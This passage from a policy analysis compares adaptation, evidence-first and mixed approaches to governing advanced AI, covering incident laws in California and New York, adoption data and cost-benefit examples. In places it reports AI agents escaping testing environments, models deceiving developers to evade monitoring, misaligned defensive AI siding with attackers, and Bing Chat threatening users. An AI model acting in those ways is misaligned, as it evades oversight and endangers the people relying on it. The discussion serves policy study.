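*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for finding such defences. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking the capability's existence and spread as given. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from building sea walls.

They want adaptation mainly because AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. As costs fall, the draft agreement's limits on training could come to apply to ever smaller developers.

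Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Oversight mostly acts on development and spread. Adaptation acts on the rest in three ways. Avoidance makes dangerous use rarer, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does.

A terrorist group might use AI to find and exploit flaws in a city's power grid. Governments could avoid some attacks by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders, which would make attacks riskier to attempt. Grid operators could defend themselves by using AI to find and patch their own flaws first, and by sharing information about intrusions. If the power goes out anyway, remedies include backup generators in hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid and compensation for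 the victims.

Some invented numbers show why it helps to work on avoidance, defence and remedy together. The expected damage is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success. With 20 attempts a year, half of them succeeding and each success costing $50 million, the expected damage is $500 million a year. If avoidance, defence and remedy each cut their own factor by 30%, there are 14 attempts, 35% succeed and each success costs $35 million, so the expected damage falls to about $170 million. Any one of them alone would have to cut its factor by about 66% to do as well. The calculation assumes that the three cuts are independent, which they may not be, because an attacker capable enough to get past the grid's defences may also know how to disable the backups.

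Finding and maintaining such measures requires a repeated cycle of three steps. First, society identifies and assesses a risk, using tests of new models, data on how people use them, and reports of incidents. For the power grid, a test might show that a new model can find flaws in industrial control software. Second, researchers look for possible responses and compare them, for example by asking whether $10 million would prevent more damage if spent on patches or on generators. Third, the operators put the chosen measures in place, check whether they work, and then expand, change or drop them. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it is good at running this cycle. As an early example, they cite work on hardening infrastructure that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely.

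The speed of the cycle matters a great deal. If one round takes a year, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow in that time by a factor of about 3.3 at the seven-month doubling rate, or 16 at the three-month rate. By the time grid operators finished their defences against one set of models, attackers might have long since moved on to newer ones. Early access for defenders, as in the hospital network example, would give them a head start.

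### What integration researchers study

Interest in this kind of research has grown as gaps in prevention have appeared. Reports of misuse rose sharply in the year to mid-2026, and new models helped people find over 1,000% more real flaws in some critical software. Defenders need enough staff to fix those flaws before attackers exploit them.

Researchers can measure some things fairly well. Developers can track what people use their models for, though sharing the results without exposing private conversations is difficult. Incident databases record reported harm, but they often draw on news stories and so miss harm that journalists don't cover. Watermarks and other marks of origin help people identify AI-generated images and text, although a determined forger can remove them.

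AI's effects on education, inequality, political radicalisation and work are hard to measure because they are spread across millions of people and have many other causes. Autonomous agents now write software and deal with each other on the web, but people know little about what they do there. Researchers have very little evidence on how criminals use AI, which makes it hard to decide which defences should come first. Even AI companies lack good basic measures of how much of their research the models do, and of whether automated safety work is keeping pace with automated work on capabilities.

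The measures under study are at very different stages of development. Some researchers are designing identity credentials for AI agents, so that a bank or a court could trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it. Others work on reputation systems and contracts for agents, on screening commercial DNA orders, or on tools that help defenders more than attackers. Chatbots that may affect users' mental health could go through trials in stages, as new medicines do. Competing developers could pool incident reports, as aircraft manufacturers pool accident data.

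Integration research also covers ways to help AI spread. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for what they call complements of automation, things that become more valuable as machines do more, such as worker training, public data and a reliable electricity grid. Rules can also help a technology spread. After the US aviation regulator wrote clear rules for small drones in 2016, registrations and commercial uses rose quickly.

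Any funding for integration would have to pay for putting known measures into practice as well as for research. Experts had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents. The biggest obstacle to marking AI-generated content is that companies have not agreed on a standard and built it into their products.

### How quickly AI has spread

The argument for this programme relies on AI being adopted slowly. One measure of adoption is the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, which since November 2025 has asked American businesses whether they used AI in any function during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in the survey covering late September and early October 2026. AI use is much higher among larger firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the latest six surveys and found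 shares of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with fewer than five.

Other estimates are much higher, mainly because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but over a third of them worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. Its customers are not a random sample of firms. The figure also leaves out free tools and doesn't measure how heavily businesses used AI, as *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) points out.

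Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends more on how heavily people use AI than on how many have tried it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, and more than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected a 0.5% rise in employment.

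*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Two-thirds of the adopters used it mainly to help workers with their tasks, and only 2% reported AI-related job cuts.

The economic effects of AI had been small up to early 2026, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but that evidence is already somewhat old. Executives looking back over three years were mostly describing the effects of models much weaker than those of late 2026, and a firm that stops hiring because of AI may not report any job cuts. Basic use also seems unlikely to take decades to spread. The share of American firms using AI will pass half in late 2029 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, or in mid-2028 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.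 Reorganising those firms around AI could still take much longer.

Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. According to TechInformed, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that in 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. A government planning worker training could make some use of these forecasts, but they cover only the next six months.

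### Fast adopters and speculative risks

The AI Futures Project objects to relying on averages, because the boldest users set the pace. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis software, doctors began asking chatbots about their patients. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The users who matter most in the project's forecasts are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know the technology best and face few rules on using it internally. By 2026 they were using their own models throughout their organisations, including to build new ones. "AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI.

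Narayanan and Kapoor reply that occasional use changes little until institutions change too, and that institutions can resist change for a very long time. In a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

Who is right depends on the harm. Mass unemployment would require thousands of firms to change how they work, so average adoption is a reasonable guide to how soon it might come. A cyberattack needs only one group of attackers with a good model. Loss of control could begin inside a single company, and slow adoption by hospitals and small businesses would not delay it.

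The two sides also disagree about whether AI progress has firm speed limits. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Driverless cars took decades because AI learns less from each hour on the road, and the project sees no reason why AI should keep learning less efficiently than people, or stop improving once it matches them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important limits lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is persuasive for medicine, where a trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, however quickly a machine learns from the results. It is less persuasive for AI research, where much of the work is running experiments on computers and where the project expects the sudden acceleration to start.

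Downstream defences might also fail against a sufficiently capable AI. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and similar controls would be valuable while systems are close to human level. But ordinary security is designed for attackers with limited resources, and the project thinks a hostile superintelligence would be more like a national spy agency targeting you personally. The defenders' own AI systems might also side with the attacker if those systems were misaligned too. Backup generators and email filters would help little in that case, and a government would need measures that act earlier, on the models themselves.

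The sharpest dispute is over what Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative risks, which further research might show to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor count catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk but not nuclear war, because observation is unlikely to settle whether a war will happen.

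The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction is unsound, since experts also disagree widely about nuclear war, and nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, a risk that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously. It also considers the distinction dangerous. In early March 2020, some commentators still treated a global pandemic as too uncertain to act on because the forecast depended on unconfirmed assumptions. By the time the evidence was conclusive, the easiest opportunities to respond had passed.

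That criticism is fair if "speculative" means "ignore for now", but Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite say that, since they want governments to fund research on risks, monitor AI in use and make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. Their category is useful for identifying the risks where research could help most, but not for deciding how much protection a government needs in the meantime. It might need quite a lot against a harm that nobody could reverse.

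The AI Futures Project nevertheless describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". Both sides support transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation.

### Many actors and few champions

Agreement among experts may not lead to much action. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that even the relatively easy measures "will be a huge challenge in practice". Oversight of frontier AI concerns a handful of companies, and one agency can lead it. Resilience depends on action by thousands of hospitals, schools, power companies and local authorities, most of which have more urgent problems than AI.

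Their incentives are often poor. Suppose a small power company could spend $2 million on backup systems that would save it an expected $1 million and save other people $5 million. Society would gain $4 million overall, but the company would lose $1 million, so it probably wouldn't buy them. A grant of slightly more than $1 million would make the purchase worthwhile for the company. Many of the measures have this structure, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect private firms to underinvest in them. Governments have a poor record too, having long neglected pandemic prevention.

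Bernardi and colleagues describe three further obstacles. The people who must act may not know about the risk, their institutions may lack the money or skills, and some measures need other countries to cooperate. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking even after they were widely known.

Integration also lacks an organised lobby. Advocates of frontier oversight have draft treaties, bills and established organisations, while Narayanan and Kapoor say that people sceptical of catastrophic risk only came together as a group in 2024. There is no general shortage of researchers. The AI Futures Project estimates that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. But research alone doesn't give a hospital a backup system. An official has to fund it, and the relevant budgets belong to separate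 departments for health, energy, education and work. A minister who prevents a power cut may have nothing visible to show for the money.

One large political advantage of integration is that partial success is still useful. A hospital that can run without its AI systems is safer even if the next hospital can't, whereas an international halt could fail if one large country refused to join. Most integration measures also leave people free to build and use AI, so they need less justification than a licence or a ban. A government could begin with the power companies and hospitals whose failure would do the most damage, without waiting for an agreement with China or a new AI law.

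## The case for putting harm detection first

Oversight and integration both work better when a government knows which harms are growing, but officials often lack the evidence. People who would put harm detection first think a government should produce this evidence before it commits to expensive rules, so that the rules address real harms.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest statements of this view. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of large models. The report's approach is "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so governments should make them share what they know and let outsiders check it.

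### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, coined the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem governments face when a technology changes faster than researchers can study it. Measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for better evidence, the harm may arrive before they have prepared for it or when nobody can prevent it any more.

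Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe the same dilemma in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026). They point out that people can know advanced AI helps with some parts of a cyberattack but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. Regulators also know less than AI companies do, and a model's behaviour in tests does not always predict its behaviour in use.

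The evidence is much better for some harms than for others. In mid-2025, Bommasani and colleagues drew on Bengio's report and found clear evidence that AI contributes to scams, non-consensual sexual images, child abuse material, bias, false information and breaches of privacy. The evidence was growing but incomplete for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought these harms were decades away, while others expected harm to whole societies within months. The evidence on hacking has since become much stronger.

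Governments can look for evidence of harm before anyone is hurt. Bommasani and colleagues count historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, and note that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. Exxon's own researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately decades ago, while the company publicly emphasised the uncertainty. But Bommasani and colleagues want governments to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do. Restricting a chatbot achieves little if it gives a criminal only what a search engine would have found.

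### Policies that produce evidence

An evidence-seeking policy makes new information available, or gets existing information to people who can use it. One such policy is to make companies disclose how people use their models. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on openness, gave them an average of only 15% for information about their models' effects after release. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host models could regularly publish download and query figures. This would also cover freely downloadable models, whose developers may not know who is using them.

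Independent researchers could find more flaws than company staff can, since there are thousands of them and their backgrounds are more varied. But many developers' terms of service prohibit this research, so someone who demonstrates a flaw risks losing access or being sued. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea. They also want a system for passing on what researchers find, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

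Employees may know about dangers that their company has not disclosed. Most existing whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider protecting people who report a wider range of risks.

Incident reporting already works this way for aircraft, vaccines and cars. Its great advantage is that regulators don't have to guess in advance what will go wrong. Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They would start with a narrow definition of an incident, so that trivial reports don't bury important ones, and widen it as gaps appear.

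Reporting systems have known weaknesses. People often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Someone also has to be paid to read the reports. The US cybersecurity agency's system for compulsory incident reports is expected to cost several billion dollars over ten years. Even $1 billion over ten years would be $100 million a year, more than the $84 million that IFP estimated for everything the government has asked of CAISI. A system that took only reports of rare, severe AI incidents would cost far less, but it would miss most of the harm.

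### What incident databases collect and miss

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses a machine-learning model to scan the world's news for reports of harm from AI and compile information about the scale of that harm. Anyone can submit reports to the nonprofit-run AI Incident Database, whose editors group reports of the same event. Most of those reports are also news stories.

Both databases are useful for finding out what kinds of harm occur. For example, the OECD monitor has an October 2026 entry on AI agents escaping their testing environments at several leading companies. But the databases can miss cases. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved, and journalists have nothing to report when a company quietly fixes a dangerous fault.

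The databases are much less useful for measuring trends. If the number of entries doubles, there may be twice as much harm, twice as many users or more journalists covering AI. Suppose a database records 100 harmful medical answers one year and 200 the next, while the number of medical questions people ask chatbots rises fivefold. The number of recorded harmful answers per question has fallen by 60%. A government needs usage figures to calculate this rate, and the companies mostly keep those private.

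### Reporting duties in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws that require reports from "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53, whose opening findings cite the governor's report, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

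The texts of the two laws, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.
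- People lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The laws differ more in their deadlines and enforcement:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
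| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

These definitions make the laws a poor source of early warning. Three of the four kinds of incident require an injury or enormous property damage. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to an injury. An agent that escaped a testing environment without hurting anyone would count only if it had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth definition describes. The laws would almost never cover fraud, discrimination or lost jobs.

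Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have a duty that may reveal more. They must send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Officials could receive these summaries before anyone has been harmed. However, the summaries depend on the company's judgement, and the fines for failing to submit them or to report an incident apply only to these large developers.

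The computing threshold may also become outdated. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about a ninth as many in two years. Its developer would then not have to report anything, however dangerous the model was. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only legislators can change them.

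California also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents (CalMatters, 2025). Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators aren't protected from retaliation, and that it is unclear what the reports will lead to. New York's final law neither protects whistleblowers nor requires outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

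Both states exempt incident reports from public-records laws. This may make companies more candid, but it means independent researchers will see only anonymised totals. New York's law also makes large developers pay for the office that receives the reports. This deserves copying because detection there doesn't compete with the other programmes for public money, though it may still compete for staff.

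### When waiting for evidence pays

A hypothetical example shows the value of evidence. Suppose a new type of AI system has a 20% chance of doing serious harm, which would cost society 100 units. A restriction would cost 15 units and prevent all of the harm. Without the restriction, the expected cost is 20 units, so a government that had to decide immediately should restrict the system.

Suppose a perfect study could show immediately whether the system is harmful. The government would restrict the system only if it was, so the expected cost, not counting the study itself, would fall from 15 units to 20% of 15, or 3 units. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to 12 units for the study.

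In practice, evidence takes time to gather. Let *f* be the share of the harm that happens before the evidence arrives. If the system is harmful, society loses 100*f* units to the harm and then 15 to the restriction. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (100*f* + 15), or 3 + 20*f*. This is below 15, the loss from restricting immediately, when *f* is below 0.6. Waiting can therefore be better even if more than half of the harm would happen before the evidence arrives, because there is an 80% chance that the restriction would be wasted.

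This limit depends heavily on the probability of harm. If that probability is 40%, the expected loss from waiting is 6 + 40*f*, and waiting is better only while *f* is below about 0.23. The quality of the evidence matters less in this example. With the original 20% probability, if the study missed a harmful system one time in five but never gave a false alarm, waiting would be better while *f* was below about 0.54.

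The government could also restrict the system now and lift the restriction if the evidence shows that the system is safe. Suppose that harm from the system and the cost of restricting it both build up evenly over time. If the government waits, it bears the cost of a late restriction only from the time the restriction starts, so the expected cost of waiting falls from 3 + 20*f* to 3 + 17*f*. With a temporary restriction, the government bears the cost for the whole period if the system is harmful, but only until the evidence arrives if the system is harmless, so the expected cost is 3 + 12*f*.

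| Share of the period before evidence arrives | Restrict permanently | Wait | Restrict until evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 25% | 15 | 7.25 | 6 |
| 50% | 15 | 11.5 | 9 |
| 75% | 15 | 15.75 | 12 |

The temporary restriction leads to a smaller loss than waiting whenever there is a delay. If the evidence arrives halfway through, the loss is also 6 units smaller than under a permanent restriction. Economists call this difference option value, the benefit of being able to change a decision after learning more.

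A temporary restriction has this advantage only if the government can lift it and the necessary evidence can still be gathered while it is in force. Keeping a model off the market prevents anyone from observing how the public uses it, so if the government needs that evidence, it might never learn enough to lift the restriction. Releasing the model to a small group first would provide some of that evidence, though the group might not include the people most likely to misuse the model.

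### Why irreversibility counts on both sides

Some effects of a hasty rule are hard to undo. Auditors and established firms may lobby to keep a rule that has become part of their business. Even if the rule is repealed, companies that moved abroad may not come back, and any deaths caused by delaying a medical tool can't be reversed.

The effects of delay can be just as permanent, as when a developer publicly releases a model's weights. Early technical choices may also become impractical to change. The internet's designers wrote its basic rules for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were calling for better computer security by the 1970s, but policymakers mostly responded to individual incidents. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of all connected computers within a day. Bommasani and colleagues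 argue that the opportunity to build in better security had passed by the time the internet became a commercial network.

Irreversibility is therefore a reason to compare how hard each mistake would be to correct. A duty to report incidents is easy to repeal, so a government loses little by introducing it early. It needs much better evidence to permanently ban a useful technology, unless the harm the ban prevents would also be permanent.

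The calculation assumes that harm builds up gradually and that people can see it. Loss of control might instead cause all its harm at once, with no visible harm beforehand. In that case, a government that waited for incidents would not act until *f* was close to 1, and the evidence for acting earlier would have to come from tests and theory.

The evidence for loss of control from AI is currently weak. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds to think its results would hold in real use. Researchers may never be able to responsibly run realistic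 tests of the most dangerous properties. The assessment covers only models released up to mid-2025, and much more capable ones were already in use when it appeared.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that governments should keep investing in better tests, without taking resources from risks with stronger evidence. They consider monitoring after release necessary but insufficient, because people might be unable to detect the worst incidents or recover from them. This seriously limits a policy of putting detection first. Such a policy can work well for fraud or bias, where early cases reveal the problem while most of the harm is still preventable, but it can't be the main protection against a disaster that gives no warning.

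### The pitfalls of evidence-based policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the best-known criticism of this approach in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, though they agree with much of it. They think evidence is indispensable, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can make it harder to get. Their targets include the politicians who opposed SB 1047 because nobody had yet observed the harms it was meant to prevent. They also criticise a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen others, which proposed a high standard of evidence for policies that commit governments heavily.

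Their first concern is that existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company corrected the problem but never published a report explaining it. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Checking whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group of people is fairly easy, but measuring the subtler associations in how it describes them is much harder. And a record of success may be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before it exploded on the next one.

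AI companies also employ and fund many of the people who produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues note that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry affiliations that it did not list. The authors later added a note saying that some affiliations were missing, but did not name them. The missing affiliations don't show that the article's argument is wrong, but a policymaker would reasonably want to know about them.

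Tobacco is the main historical warning. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but they funded a campaign to make the science look unsettled. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Packets carried a mild warning from 1966, but the companies did not settle with the states until 1998.

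The tobacco precedent shows that an industry can use calls for more research to delay regulation, and that the delay can be deadly. It fits some AI risks better than others. Tobacco companies hid decisive evidence, so compulsory disclosure could have saved many lives. AI companies may be hiding evidence about how often their models harm users, but they probably don't have conclusive evidence about whether a future system would escape control. Disclosure would therefore help much more with harm to users than with loss of control.

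### Rules that don't have to wait

Casper and colleagues propose separating substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A lack of scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce the labelling requirement sooner.

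They list 15 process rules and institutions that would produce evidence without assuming which risks are real. Governments would set up AI institutes and register frontier models. Developers would assess their models' risks, pay for independent assessments, monitor models after release, and document their security, computing resources and shutdown procedures. The list also includes labels on AI-generated content, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since adopted several of the measures for the largest developers.

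Requiring documentation matters because companies have a reason to avoid it. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help an opponent in court. If the law required every developer to record its risks and precautions, a court could compare a company's records with those of its competitors, and a careless company would stand out. Casper and colleagues think this would push developers to match the best practice in the industry. It would work only if someone checked the documents, since a company could write long reports that reveal little.

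Critics worry that such rules would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. On the burden, Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to take the most demanding measures on the list. This is a good answer for companies with billions in revenue, but smaller developers would need exemptions or simpler forms. On stricter rules, Casper and colleagues think that if the evidence later persuades legislators to restrict AI, that is a decision for a democracy to make.

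The two sides agree on most of what a government should do first. Both want developers to disclose their safety practices, outsiders to test models, employees to be able to speak up, and incidents to be reported to the authorities. Both use the history of tobacco to explain why companies' own assurances are not enough. Bommasani and colleagues also accept that a government may have to act before anyone has observed a harm, and that the consequences of inaction would be extremely severe if the most worried experts are right.

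Several of the measures they share, such as independent assessments before release, belong to oversight, so producing evidence first would mean starting parts of two programmes at once. The main remaining disagreement is about how much evidence a government needs before imposing a costly restriction, such as a ban on training more powerful models. In the invented example, that depends on how likely the harm is and how much of it would happen before the evidence arrived. Nobody knows either number for the most serious risks.

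## The case for a mixed programme that changes with the evidence

A government that cannot tell how likely or how sudden the worst harms are could pursue a mix of measures rather than a single priority. It could fund whatever would help in most futures now, prepare the more costly measures without adopting them, and decide on those as evidence comes in.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this approach in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. They review the forecasts of when AGI will arrive, find specific dates unreliable, and ask what a government should do without a date.

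### The costs of preparing too early and too late

People often argue that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be worse than being overprepared. Sarma and colleagues partly agree. If AGI arrived in the early 2030s and governments had done little, companies might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards while regulators struggled to respond. If it didn't arrive until 2050, a government that had started preparing in the 2020s would have paid early for testers, specialists and monitoring, all of which it could use anyway.

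The harms of acting too early are easier to overlook. Compliance costs burden start-ups more than large companies. Restrictions on open models could leave a few companies with most of the power, and badly written limits could stop defenders from using the AI tools they already have. Nobody can count the research that never began. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument for early preparation has no natural stopping point, since people can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

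Starting early is easier to justify for building capacity than for imposing restrictions. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per specialist, 40 more government testers would cost about $14 million a year and would not restrict anyone. A badly drafted licensing law could cost much more, and that cost would not appear in any budget.

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on timing. Some are worth having whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. For governments, these are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Others depend on a particular timetable. Imposing strict safety requirements now makes sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it is far away. A government can still adopt such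 policies, but it should state its assumption about timing and plan to revisit it.

Most of the spending that Sarma and colleagues recommend in every scenario would go to bodies such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Their advice therefore favours oversight and detection at first. Integration gets most of its share later, through policies that respond to new evidence.

### Matching each policy to its own signal

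An AI system can have a capability for years before many people use it, and society may take even longer to change. Sarma and colleagues therefore match each kind of policy to a different signal.

Safety policy should respond to demonstrated capability. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it, so government testers need access before release. They also have to judge whether the capability would help an attacker, who might still lack a laboratory. Sarma and colleagues would plan for the shorter plausible timelines here, because setting up a testing body too early is a much less serious mistake than being surprised by a dangerous capability.

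They would support innovation continuously, whatever the forecasts. Research programmes and training take years to produce results, and stopping and restarting them whenever expectations shift would waste money. This is the least neutral part of their advice because it includes support for domestic AI research, which someone who fears a take-off might see as bringing the danger closer.

Economic policy can respond to observed effects, such as job losses and changes in wages or productivity, but governments have to build the means of responding beforehand. Funding better unemployment insurance, creating retraining places, and letting workers keep their benefits when they change jobs all take years of legislation and administration.

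Suppose a benefit scheme takes three years to legislate and build, but only three months to activate once it exists, and AI starts putting 100,000 people a month out of work. If the government begins when the losses appear, 3.9 million people will lose their jobs before it can pay anyone, compared with 300,000 if the scheme is already in place. The drawback is that the country pays to set up a scheme it may never use. Sarma and colleagues add a political reason to prepare early, which is that voters may stop supporting investment in AI if they don't trust the government to manage the disruption.

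Officials also need triggers for reviewing policy. Sarma and colleagues suggest a review when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They would not let a trigger set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and policy barely changed. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about their significance when AI crosses them.

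This caution is reasonable, but a minister can hold a review and then do nothing, especially if the appropriate response would be unpopular. Xavier's framework, in which stricter controls take effect when named warning signs appear, is less flexible but harder to ignore. Adaptive pathways, a planning method that sets out possible policy changes in advance, lies between the two.

### What the two camps agree on

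A mixed programme is easier to pass if people with opposite expectations support it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, showed that this was possible. People from both sides wrote it together after a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who belongs to neither group, wrote the first draft.

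Both camps want governments, companies or researchers to:

- study how to align AI, and how to control systems that may be misaligned anyway
- keep current AI from controlling critical systems on its own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions
- make developers disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors check models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers
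- build enough expertise in government to follow the industry
- help AI spread through the economy, partly so that defenders can use it
- watch for rapid AI progress that a company is keeping secret.

All three programmes would get something from this list. The authors presented these measures as sensible in any future, but they also shared expectations about the next few years. They expected AI to behave much like other technologies until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well, faster and more cheaply. Until then, people would move to other tasks when AI took over one, and industries would hand over work gradually. Both camps thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the "AI 2027" camp thought so only narrowly, with median dates between 2030 and 2035. None of them would have been very surprised if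 AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

Parts of this picture are already out of date. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, so one camp has largely abandoned the shared timetable. The case for the measures still holds because neither camp tied it to a date, but governments may have much less time to carry them out.

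The two camps' agreement does not extend to strong AGI. They still dispute how fast AI can improve and whether defences outside the model would hold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both camps want governments to know about any rapid self-improvement, but the article does not propose a limit on it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

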